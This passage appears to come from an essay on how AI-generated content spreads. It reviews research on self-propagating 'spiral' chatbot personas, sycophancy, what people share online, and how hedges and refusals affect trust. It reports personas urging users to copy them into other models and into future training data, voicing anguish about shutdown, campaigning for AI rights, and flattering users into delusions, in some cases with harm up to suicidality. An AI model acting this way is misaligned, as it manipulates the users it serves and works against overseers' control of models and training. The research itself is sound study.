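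Lopez describes several ways the personas spread. "Seeds" are short prompts that call up a spiral persona in somebody else's chatbot. She tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. "Spores" are fuller records of a particular persona that let a user restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Most users kept their spores private, but some published them. Transfers between models were fairly common, and the AI itself often suggested them. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get into the training data of later models.

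Other pairs campaigned for AI rights, which Lopez considers the most honest of the projects. Advocacy doesn't copy a persona, but it may help keep the underlying model available. After users protested against the withdrawal of GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it within days. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models. Nothing in the notice indicates that users with spiral personas were the deciding factor in restoring the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

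### Limits of the hand search

Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit when readers asked her how many there were. She guessed that the true total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands, and TechRepublic reported her estimate as about 10,000 at one point in 2025. She puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million in her essay, so 10,000 cases would be about one user in 19,000. Nobody knows how many people encountered a similar persona but did not post about it.

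This gap weakens the claim that the personas get users to copy them, because Lopez searched public posts and so was bound to find users who post. If only one spiral persona in a hundred led to a post, her sample would look much the same. She lists heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of unaffected users from the same forums, so we can't tell whether these factors raise the risk or merely describe people who post about AI consciousness.

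Public posts also seldom show who first proposed posting, but private chat logs can. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. In one log, the user took the first step by asking for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations, revising it along the way. One log isn't enough to establish how often users take the first step. Many participants came from a support group, and others had already appeared in news stories, so they don't represent chatbot users in general.

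### The pattern and its symptom

Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis and keeps the word "parasite" for cases that harm the user. She thinks most of these relationships are harmful, mainly because the chatbot reinforces false beliefs. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asked what the comparison would predict if we took it seriously.

Douglas argues that the persona is only a symptom of what replicates, which is a pattern of information that can exist both in people and in language models. He likens this pattern to a virus, which cannot move or act by itself, so the persona would be something like the cough that a virus causes.

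Douglas argues that a persona may be kind and sincere, so far as those words apply to software, and still belong to a pattern that harms users as it spreads. Kindness may even help the pattern spread, since people will do more for a gentle companion than for one that is obviously scheming. Similarly, if users are more likely to copy personas that express anguish about being shut down, such personas will become common whether or not anything is suffering. Douglas doesn't conclude from this that people may ignore what the personas say.

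### Why the route should affect the harm

A biological parasite that takes more from its host can often reproduce faster, but it may disable the host before it has spread. The same trade-off applies to personas that spread through public posts, where the total number of posts is the number per week multiplied by the number of weeks the user keeps posting. In an invented example, a mild persona leads to one post a week for a year, or 52 posts. A harsher persona that exhausts its user after four weeks spreads further only if it leads to more than 13 posts a week.

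Douglas applies this reasoning to four routes.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Least, and both sides may even benefit |
| Public evangelism | To stay well enough to post | More, although visible illness makes a poor advertisement |
| Training data for later models | To upload the text | A great deal |
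| Direct transfer between AI systems | Nothing | No limit, because harm to people doesn't slow the spread |

Even where harm doesn't limit copying, selection favours harmful versions only if whatever causes the harm also produces more copies. Douglas gives one way this could happen on the public route, where a user's breakdown may attract attention. For training data, the argument shows only that selection doesn't act against harmful versions.

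Moore and colleagues' participants came to harm in long private conversations, and some became suicidal. This doesn't refute Douglas, who predicts less harm from private relationships but not zero harm, and the researchers had deliberately looked for people who had been hurt. Douglas also warns that private personas could evolve to demand as much devotion as a user can give while still functioning.

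### Douglas's predictions

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to a particular route, platform or type of user. He expected behaviour that helps a persona survive a move between models, such as seeking continuity or advocating AI rights, to become standard. Decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols would drift or be replaced, perhaps by get-rich-quick talk. If AI companies or websites suppressed the personas, he expected subtler ones to appear within months. His least certain prediction was that there would be many mild cases of harm and some dramatic ones, with few in between.

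He set a date, late 2026, only for the first prediction. If the phenomenon still looked as uniform then, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas kept using several routes at once, that would be evidence against the usefulness of the parasite comparison.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the comparison of strains that would settle the question. In 2025, Lopez's pairs often combined several kinds of project, so any specialisation would have to be new. There may also be too few cases left for strains to form. One reader argued in reply to Douglas that new cases had stopped appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone. Douglas had allowed for this, because a small population goes through few generations, but he accepted that the parasite comparison would then be of little use for forecasting.

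### Whether the personas try to spread

Lopez distinguishes "emergent" parasites, whose behaviour happens to perpetuate them, from "agentic" ones, which perpetuate themselves deliberately. She thinks most cases are emergent. Users often want to bring out such a persona and then to show it off. In later comments, however, she wrote that she was increasingly convinced that it makes sense to speak of the personas as trying.

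Her best evidence is one transcript, which she reads as showing the persona manipulating the user into a project to spread seeds. But the conversation began with a seed, so the push to spread may have come from that text and not from any goal of the persona's. Better evidence would be a conversation without a seed in which the chatbot raised the idea of copying unprompted and changed its approach when the user declined.

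Douglas's argument holds whether or not the personas intend to spread, because selection requires no intention. Intention would affect how fast the pattern adapts, because a system that can model its audience could improve its message without waiting for trial and error. One reader thought this undermined the predictions. Douglas replied that people can reason too, yet much of human culture improved by selection. For example, people kept methods of preparing food that worked without knowing why. He still lists reasoning as a weakness of the comparison, along with how easily texts recombine, how quickly models are replaced, and people's control over training and platforms.

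### Sympathy

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, replying to Lopez, offered a simpler explanation of the users' behaviour. The personas claim to be sentient beings in a precarious position, and anyone who believed that might well post strange texts on Reddit to help them. This would be misguided altruism, whereas a parasite's host doesn't normally choose to help it. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that describes the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians believe it.

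Lopez answered that many users also enjoyed an inflated sense of their own importance, and that their willingness was little evidence against parasitism. An ant infected with the *Cordyceps* fungus might feel happy as it climbed to the place where the fungus releases its spores, but the fungus would still be a parasite.

I think the parasite comparison and the explanation based on sympathy can both be right about the cases while explaining different things. Sympathy may be what makes users copy some personas more than others, in which case it is the mechanism of selection rather than an alternative to it. But nostalgebraist is right that we can predict little from the parasite comparison until somebody specifies why people copy the personas. If sympathy is the main reason, the personas should spread less wherever people stop believing that chatbots are sentient, however good the seeds are.

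### Sycophancy

A chatbot that mostly agrees with its user could produce much of this without any evolution. Someone who wonders whether the AI is conscious gets encouragement, asks a bolder question and gets more encouragement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that such a loop can mislead even a person who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

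In Moore and colleagues' logs, the chatbots often agreed with users. In 37.5% of chatbot messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Sycophancy explains why one user's beliefs grow, and it might explain why cases clustered on one model. It doesn't explain why strangers with different interests ended up with spirals. Either the users copied from one another or the models already tended towards spirals.

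### The same themes without copying

Language models learn from largely overlapping collections of text, so they may produce the same themes independently. The essay *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), on a personal website, raises this as an objection to Lopez's interpretation of "the ache", a word many of the personas used for their lack of continuity between chats. Lopez thought the word's frequency might be a sign of real experience if the personas had arrived at it separately. The essay adds that newer models may have learned from the spiral posts.

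Models can drift into spiritual language even when no human takes part in the conversation. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had pairs of identical models exchange 60 messages, with an open-ended prompt and no task. Four of the seven models, from four different companies, moved into meditative and symbolic language within the first half and stayed there. Anthropic had earlier reported the same drift in Claude Opus 4 and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave similar descriptions of inner experience when prompts directed them to attend to their own processing.

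Neither result rules out copying, because models trained after spring 2025 may have seen spiral posts. Older examples avoid this problem. In a reply to Lopez, John David Pressman cited a LLaMa 2 passage he had published in September 2023. He also said that themes such as recursion, the void and holograms had kept recurring when he and his friends experimented with early models, but that he had never seen "the ache". The broad themes may therefore arise independently, while "the ache" could have spread by copying or come from a habit of GPT-4o.

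A little arithmetic shows why a sudden boom can't decide between the two. Suppose that *a* new cases arise independently each week and that each of last week's new cases leads to *R* more through copying. This week's new cases are then

n = a + R × (last week's new cases)

If R is below 1, the weekly number of new cases settles at a / (1 − R). To use invented numbers, 200 new cases a week could come from 200 independent cases with no copying, or from 100 independent cases with R at 0.5. If the model that produces the independent cases disappears, new cases stop at once when there is no copying, but with R at 0.5 they fall to 100, then 50, then 25 a week. With R above 1, they keep growing.

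The decline in August 2025 and the reported end of new cases at scale after GPT-4o's retirement are rather weak evidence that R was below 1 on the remaining models. GPT-4o returned within days in August, and Lopez had the impression afterwards that numbers were still rising, but more slowly.

### What descent with modification would look like

To show that spiral personas evolve, researchers would need evidence of descent with modification, meaning that later copies inherit changes made in earlier ones. Shared themes aren't enough, since models can produce them independently. Arbitrary details are better evidence. If a misspelling or an invented name in one persona's text turned up in later texts by users who had seen it, copying would be the likely explanation. Scholars use shared copying errors in the same way to reconstruct the family trees of medieval manuscripts. Researchers would also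 have to show that selection occurred, with some inherited changes making people copy a text more often.

Researchers could measure inheritance directly by giving several different seeds to several models and comparing the resulting personas. If a persona resembles its seed whichever model runs it, its traits are inherited through the seed. If every seed brings out much the same persona on a given model, the seed is only a trigger. A reader of Lopez's essay compared this second possibility to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Little information passes between them, because the other proteins could already misfold in that way. Douglas also thinks prions may be a better analogy than viruses. In cultural attraction theory, a prion-like persona is an attractor, and selection among seeds would have very little variation to act on.

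The evidence for inheritance is still slight. One reader of Lopez's essay reported that a condensed description of a persona brought it back on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though reasoning models tended to return to normal. A user described by Moore and colleagues produced modified copies of a persona by repeatedly revising its text, but only within that user's own chats.

Models can influence one another's style. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Debates between two copies of one model ended in that model's characteristic style. When different models debated, some shifted their partners towards their own habits. Claude Haiku, for example, drew others into commenting on the conversation, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This makes transmission between AI systems plausible, though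 a shift during one debate may not last after it ends.

To test more cleanly whether the personas spread through training data, the essay on Lopez proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral posts written after April 2025 and one without. If only the model trained on the posts produced the distinctive vocabulary under neutral prompts, copying through training data would be the best explanation.

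### The part played by emotional and social content

Spiral personas also have most of the features that content biases favour. They are counterintuitive and social, and the prospect of losing a companion is frightening. Lopez describes many users as energised and hopeful about a new era, which fits a bias towards emotionally arousing content better than a bias towards bad news. People might therefore have shared these personas widely even if no chatbot had suggested it.

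Researchers could distinguish the two views by comparing personas with equally emotional and social content, only some of which encourage users to recreate them. If the encouragement makes no difference to how much users copy the personas, the content-bias view is enough to explain the copying. Nostalgebraist found the texts intensely boring without belief in the personas, which suggests that the prose alone isn't the attraction.

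If this view is right, hedged language should not in itself make a persona spread less. A persona that expressed doubt about its own consciousness could still spread if it led users to copy it, but it would give them less reason to feel they were rescuing somebody. An ordinary assistant that answers a question and stops gives them no such reason. Lopez noticed that people who posted confident, AI-written manifestos often hedged them with a disclaimer about how little they knew of the subject. A reader who copies only the seed from such a post does not copy the disclaimer.

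## The view that sharers' goals and platforms matter more than content

People who post an AI answer usually want something from the post, even if only to look clever or join a conversation. On the third view, their goals and the platform they use explain more about what spreads than the appeal of the content does. The same chatbot answer could then do well in one community and badly in another.

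In *The cultural ecology of social media*, Acerbi (2026) makes this case for social media in general. He doesn't discuss AI output, and he relies on studies of posts that people wrote, so any application of the view to chatbots is an inference.

### What people gain from posting

Acerbi builds on *The ecological approach to culture* (2025), in which Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André propose studying culture with the tools of behavioural ecology. They treat culture as something people produce because it benefits them in their circumstances, whereas most cultural evolution research treats it as something people inherit from one another. Acerbi therefore starts from the producer's standpoint, and counts anyone who writes, reposts or likes something as a producer.

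He argues that people often post to manage their reputation, signal allegiance or join in. An academic who links to a colleague's paper informs other people, but may mainly want to show that they keep up with the field. Someone who mocks the other party may be writing for allies and not expect to persuade anybody. A person who fills in a meme template is joining in with their friends. Information spreads in all these cases, but often as a by-product.

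When people post some kinds of content less often, it can look as though readers like that content less. Acerbi cites a study which found that women promote their own papers much less than men do, even after controlling for status and productivity. Papers by women tend to get less attention on social media, and this may reflect less self-promotion rather than bias among readers. Similarly, if people who receive careful AI answers seldom post them, such answers will be scarce online even if readers have nothing against them.

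Researchers disagree about how far to take the ecological approach. Boyer (2025), in *Ecology and the production of cultural materials*, welcomes it because it avoids the ambiguous idea of cultural "inheritance" and leads to more precise hypotheses about why people produce culture. Tennie (2025) objects in the title of a reply, *Ecological frameworks should not deny the importance of transmission*. Acerbi's own version is moderate, since he accepts that a post must still be intelligible and appealing enough for others to pick it up.

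### Threats as a way to look vigilant

According to the content-bias view, threatening material spreads because it attracts attention and is easy to remember. Acerbi suggests that people also pass it on because warning others makes them look alert and competent.

The experiments by Boyer and Parren support part of this. In the first, 111 people compared two descriptions of the same trek, computer program or recipe. One description of the trek mentioned leeches that cause deep burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. The author who mentioned leeches seemed more competent to 73% of participants, and the other author to 22%. The result for the recipe was less clear, at 62 people to 45, and could be chance. In a second experiment, the rival description mentioned a drawback that wasn't dangerous. On all three topics, more participants still favoured the author who warned of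 danger, so a general respect for bad news doesn't explain the effect.

These results show how audiences judge people who give warnings, but they don't show why people give them. If people share threats to look vigilant, a threatening detail should increase sharing more when friends can see who shared the story than when the sharer is anonymous. Acerbi's earlier sharing experiment showed no such pattern, but sharing a story that didn't concern one's friends would have displayed little vigilance.

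If Acerbi is right about the motive, a chatbot's mistakes should be as useful to a vigilant poster as its warnings. A post saying "Look what it told me to do" also warns readers, and it works better when the chatbot stated its mistake confidently.

### Reading and sharing on the BBC website

People don't necessarily share what they like to read. *The social news gap* (Bright, 2016) compared the reading and sharing of BBC stories. According to Acerbi, the most read categories were not the most shared, and the correlation was slightly negative. People read the accidents and disasters category most, but they shared social welfare and science and technology most. Bright also found that editors could influence sharing by signalling that a story was important, though not for topics such as crime and disasters.

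Acerbi thinks people share the worthier stories to appear competent and committed. That is plausible, but records of reading and sharing don't show people's motives. People may not share a story about a plane crash because they don't want to upset their friends. A defender of content biases could also reply that one set of biases affects what people read and another affects what they pass on. Bright's result does show that clicks are a poor guide to sharing, so many people may read an AI answer without any of them posting it.

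### Copied text on Facebook

Between 2009 and 2011, Facebook users who wanted to pass on a friend's status update generally had to copy and paste it, which gave them a chance to change it. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed 4,087 texts that spread this way. One version of a text beginning "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" appeared word for word over 470,000 times. About 11% of copies of this text introduced a change. Adamic and colleagues report that rate for this text alone and call it modest, but Acerbi gives it as the average for all the texts and calls it extremely high.

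Some of the changes clearly suited the people who made or copied them. Adamic and colleagues scored users' politics from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). People who posted versions about health care averaged −0.87, those who posted a version saying nobody should be without a beer averaged 0.22, and those who posted versions attacking taxes averaged 0.97. People could use the same template to signal opposite allegiances, as Acerbi's view predicts.

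However, most of the texts also fit a model in which nobody's purposes matter. In this model, called a Yule process, every existing copy is equally likely to be the next one copied, and a fixed fraction μ of new copies contain a change. A common version stays common only because there are more copies of it to find. When μ is small, the model predicts how unequal the versions will be:

G = (1 − μ) / (1 + μ)

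G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all versions are equally common and approaches 1 if a single version dominates. When μ is 0.11, G is about 0.80. Across 876 texts that spread mostly between friends, μ and G had a correlation of −0.97, and most texts lay close to the model's predictions. Most edits therefore seem to have made little difference to a version's success. The exceptions mainly involved requests to copy the text. For example, versions containing "paste if you agree" were on average 2.84 times as common as versions of the same text without that phrase.

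People also changed some parts of a text more than others. A four-word sequence from the middle of the most popular version survived in 70% of the other versions, compared with 59% for the opening words and 50% for the last ones. The beginning and end may have been less essential, or people may have missed them when selecting the text with a mouse. Chatbots often put their caveats at the end, so a pasted AI answer could lose its caveat even if the person pasting it had no objection to it.

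The risk that content changes as it spreads probably depends on the site. Simmons, Adamic and Adar (2011) found in *Memes Online* that even quotations often change as they spread, and that the likelihood of a change depends on the authority of the source and the type of site that copies it.

### Platforms and communities as niches

Acerbi compares platforms, and the communities within them, to ecological niches that reward different behaviour. Platforms differ in who their audience is, what the software makes easy, which reactions it counts and how it ranks posts. On Facebook, a person's relatives and colleagues may see the same post, whereas on X most of the audience may be strangers. Acerbi expects professional networks such as LinkedIn to reward accuracy and expertise. He expects the same of newsletters, because subscribers come back and can hold a writer accountable for past claims, but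 he knows of no studies of modern newsletters.

His main example of a niche comes from *Positive sentiment and expertise predict the diffusion of archaeological content* (Bonacchi, Krzyzanska and Acerbi, 2025), a study of 132,230 tweets with the hashtag #archaeology. Positive tweets got more retweets. Tweets with threatening words got fewer, about 7% fewer for one such word and 24% fewer for five. Tweets by people who described themselves as archaeologists or historians were retweeted most on average, though the estimates for different kinds of user overlapped considerably. Tweets about ancient aliens were among the least retweeted.

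Acerbi presents this as a study of archaeologists, among whom positive updates and professional achievements did well. But anyone could use the hashtag, and tweets about training and careers were among the least retweeted. The study shows that threat and negativity aren't an advantage everywhere, but it doesn't show that reputation is the reason. Bonacchi and colleagues discuss nostalgia as a possible explanation, and a liking for a comforting past would be a content bias.

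Results for political tweets vary too. Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, found that negativity increased sharing more for public figures than for ordinary users. But Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack (2022), in *Emotions and virality*, examined over 3,000 tweets by five Austrian party leaders and found that negative tweets were less likely to be retweeted than positive ones. High-arousal tweets were shared more than calm ones, which matches Berger and Milkman's finding for emailed news.

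### How much content explains

Acerbi's broadest argument is that content predicts engagement poorly. Statistical models of engagement often account for only 10 to 20% of the variation between posts (an R² of 0.1 to 0.2), and some account for considerably less. He acknowledges that a few studies have found moderate effects.

One of his sources, *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* (Schöne, Parkinson and Goldenberg, 2021), is a study of reactions to the 2016 US presidential election. Tweets with more negative language tended to get more retweets, both among 346,730 tweets mourning Hillary Clinton's defeat and among 278,188 celebrating Donald Trump's victory. But the study's models accounted for only 7% and 11% of the variation in retweets, even though they also included each user's follower count.

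A low R² gives Acerbi's view only limited support, because the unexplained variation may not come from people's goals. Some of it comes from crude measurement. Schöne, Parkinson and Goldenberg found that scores from two programs for measuring emotional language had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.62. Luck also contributes. In a Yule process, some versions become vastly more common than others even though all are equally good, and nobody could predict which ones from their content or people's goals. To support Acerbi's view, researchers would need to add posters' goals and platforms to the statistical model and show that its predictions improve substantially.

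### One answer, three posts

Suppose someone photographs a handwritten prescription and asks a chatbot to explain it. The chatbot reads the terrible handwriting correctly, gets the maximum daily dose wrong, and ends by advising the user to confirm the dose with a pharmacist. Three people post the answer.

A critic of AI who wants to show that chatbots are dangerous crops the screenshot to the wrong dose, because the caveat would make the mistake look less reckless. An enthusiast who wants to show what the technology can do posts the deciphered handwriting and leaves out the caveat, which he sees as clutter. A pharmacist who wants to look careful in front of colleagues and patients posts the whole answer, corrects the dose and draws attention to the last line.

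Only the pharmacist's post keeps the caveat, though all three posters started from the same text. The critic's followers see a reckless chatbot and the enthusiast's followers see a brilliant one, but neither group learns that it had told the user to check. If most posters are critics or enthusiasts, caveats will be rare online even if nobody dislikes them.

The content-bias view can explain the first two posts just as well, since a dangerous dose is a threat and an impressive feat arouses awe. It explains the pharmacist's choice less easily, because she chose the dullest part of the answer to suit her purpose.

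### Where cautious AI content should do well

The predictions in the table follow from Acerbi's argument. All of them are inferences, and none comes from data on AI output.

| Setting | What the poster gains | Prospects for a hedged AI answer (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist forum or professional network | A reputation for accuracy among people who can check | Good, if the doubt is justified |
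| Newsletter with regular subscribers | Trust that builds up over time | Good, because there is room for caveats and mistakes are remembered |
| Group of political allies | Approval for taking the right side | Poor, unless doubt is what the group stands for |
| Account that earns money from views | Reach | Poor, because a caveat takes up time and softens the point |
| Appeal for help in an emergency | Quick action by other people | Poor, because people need clear instructions |

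Specialists are likely to reward calibration more than hedging. A doctor who adds "may" to a well-established fact will look unsure rather than careful. Posting an unedited chatbot answer, however cautious, could also embarrass a specialist if colleagues see it as lazy.

A chatbot's admission that it might be wrong could spread widely among people who distrust AI, as proof that they were right. They would then be sharing the chatbot's caution to show which side they are on, and few of them would need to care about the question the chatbot was answering.

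### The reply from content biases

Defenders of the content-bias view can answer that small effects accumulate over millions of posts, which Acerbi concedes. But the number of posts matters less than how many times people copy from copies. Suppose that half of the AI answers in circulation are hedged and that people share unhedged ones 2% more often. After one round of sharing, the hedged share is 49.5%, whether there are a hundred posts or a hundred million. After 35 rounds, each copying from the last, it is about 33%. This invented example shows why a slight preference matters most for material that people keep passing on.

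They can also reply that sharers anticipate what their audience likes. A poster who wants attention will choose alarming material if it gets attention, so the audience's biases still determine what spreads. Acerbi accepts much of this. He treats attention as a goal that serves all the others, and cites evidence that people adjust their posting to the likes they receive.

Some data support both sides. *Why social media users like sharing negative news*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, reports that Facebook users wrote 98% more posts about negative articles than about positive ones, and Twitter users wrote 34% more. Negative articles had an advantage on both platforms, as expected from a content bias, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the platform. The difference fits poorly with Acerbi's expectation that people will be more guarded on Facebook, where family and colleagues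 can see their posts.

An experiment could better distinguish the two views. Researchers could show people AI answers with and without a caveat and randomly tell them that specialists, friends or anonymous strangers would see what they shared. If the caveat reduced sharing by about the same amount for every audience, content would be the better explanation. Sharers' goals would be the better explanation if the caveat reduced sharing with strangers but increased sharing with specialists. To test whether people anticipate their audience's reaction, the researchers could tell some participants that the audience had liked cautious posts before, and see whether those participants shared more answers with the caveat.

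Data on what people save privately would also help show why they share unqualified answers, since a bookmark doesn't affect a person's reputation. If people saved the careful version of an answer but posted the unqualified one, the preference for unqualified answers would come from the demands of posting. If they also saved the unqualified version, the preference would more likely be their own.

If people simply prefer flat answers, careful AI answers would have to become more appealing in order to circulate. If sharers' goals matter more, platforms could help by making a reputation for accuracy more visible, as Acerbi suggests. He doubts that they would do so without outside pressure, because they make their money from engagement.

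## The view that usefulness and track record reward calibrated AI

The fourth view is more hopeful about careful AI answers. People mostly use chatbots to get something done, and they should make fewer mistakes with a system whose confidence matches how often it is right. If they can find out which answers were right and notice this benefit, they will return to the system, recommend it and perhaps copy its way of expressing doubt, while overconfident systems will lose users.

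### Confidence as a sign of competence

People who know little else about two advisers tend to believe the more confident one. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. Confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought an adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

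Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that confidence often went together with accuracy in earlier studies of real advice, so listeners may have been rational to trust confident speakers. That rule fails when a speaker can sound sure without penalty, whatever they know, as a language model can.

### When errors come to light

Confidence can make a speaker less credible once listeners learn that the speaker was wrong. In two experiments on testimony, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), an error did more damage to a witness who had been confident about it than to one who hadn't, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. In a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), participants chose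 between two witnesses who gave opposing accounts of a car accident. Credibility depended on whether the witness's confidence had been justified, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed.

These researchers suggest that people presume a speaker is well calibrated, which favours confident speakers, until the evidence goes against it. Dropping that presumption seems to take some maturity. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and children aged five and six all judged a speaker's credibility by confidence and accuracy, but only the adults also used calibration.

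The witness experiments gave participants the evidence of error without their having to look for it. Sah and colleagues tested how much this matters. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser, whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. The adviser was right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them, and participants learned the true weight each time. Accurate advisers gained from sounding confident, while confident advisers who were wrong got low credibility ratings.

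In the second study, feedback was either unavailable or costly. Confident advisers now had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying a more confident adviser's performance record. This is awkward for the view, because confidence discourages people from checking whether it is justified.

### What AI users believe

Those advisers were all presented as human. Experiments with AI answers have measured trust (how much people say they trust a system), reliance (how often they act on its answers), accuracy (how often they end up right) and preference (which replies they like). A hedge can raise one of these and lower another.

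Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions on a 100-point scale before and after reading an AI response. The response was hedged ("might"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). On average, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Extra detail, such as more citations and statistics, moved beliefs further and made people more likely to change sides.

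The responses that Wu and colleagues call "medium confidence" were plainly worded and expressed no doubt, so the result isn't evidence for moderate uncertainty, despite the label. The factual answers were also always correct, so every hedge on them was unwarranted and could only keep people from accepting the truth. If some answers had been wrong, hedges might also have protected people from believing them.

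There is some better evidence that expressing moderate uncertainty can make a speaker seem more trustworthy or expert, at least to some listeners and on questions where doubt makes sense. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better task performance than wording that was too timid or too confident. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain.

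### Reliance across languages

A hedge conveys more doubt in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to three models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to say how sure they were. Across the five languages, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, with rates from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The overall rate for the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.1, was 49%.

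GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, and 59% of its expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak ones such as "I think". This hedging may not protect Japanese users. In one experiment, bilingual people saw the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English equivalent, perhaps because Japanese speakers say "I think" so habitually that it is weak evidence of doubt.

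Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely even more on plain answers than on emphatic ones. Models seldom indicate how confident they are unless prompted, so ordinary chatbot answers are the plain kind that people question least.

### Where the hedge falls

If people do respond to hedges, the benefit depends on whether the AI hedges when it is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, and GPT-4.1, an AI model, picks it out and places it where the person can't see. They showed recorded moves to 210 people in Britain, who decided whether to accept each move or intervene.

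| What the AI's message contained | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece as well | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges wherever the model reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

The researchers could place the hedges in the third row only because they knew which moves were wrong. Compared with the description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and of correct moves by only five. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty cut acceptance of wrong moves by seven points and of correct moves by 19. The experiment was a particularly hard test, because the model's reported confidence predicted whether these moves were correct no better than chance. Even so, a system that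 simply hedges more could leave its users worse off, and its track record would then count against it.

Other evidence suggests that models often hedge in the wrong places. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that most models they tested, including GPT-5, hedged in ways that were a poor guide to accuracy. Careful prompting and further training made the hedging more reliable.

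### Refusals

A system can also avoid error by declining to answer, but people dislike this. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate an AI's responses to 18 general questions. Some responses were correct, some were false and, for most participants, two or four were refusals. On a five-point satisfaction scale, participants rated false answers about 0.75 points below correct ones, and refusals far below both. They also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they were more satisfied with an answer they had some reason to doubt than with no answer.

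A brief explanation, such as saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were only two refusals, but made no clear difference when there were four. Refusals didn't lower participants' overall rating of the system, except among people with a strong need for definite answers.

Participants also judged a refusing system's remaining answers to be no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. This is only limited evidence against the idea that people reward caution, because half of the remaining answers were false in every condition. The refusing systems were no more reliable when they did answer, so participants were right not to give them credit. Whether people would notice a system that refused only when it would have been wrong is still an open question.

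### The case for faithful uncertainty

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models don't have to choose between guessing and refusing. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer given with suitable doubt is only a hypothesis for the user to consider.

Yona and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and models are only moderately good at it. They simulate a well-calibrated model with typical discrimination that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by refusing, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged instead,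 users would still get those answers.

Yona and colleagues aim for what they call faithful uncertainty, meaning that the wording of each answer should match how sure the model is internally. "I am uncertain" would mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. In principle a model can do this without knowing whether its answer is true, because it only has to report its own state. They compare such a model to a good doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than for knowing everything.

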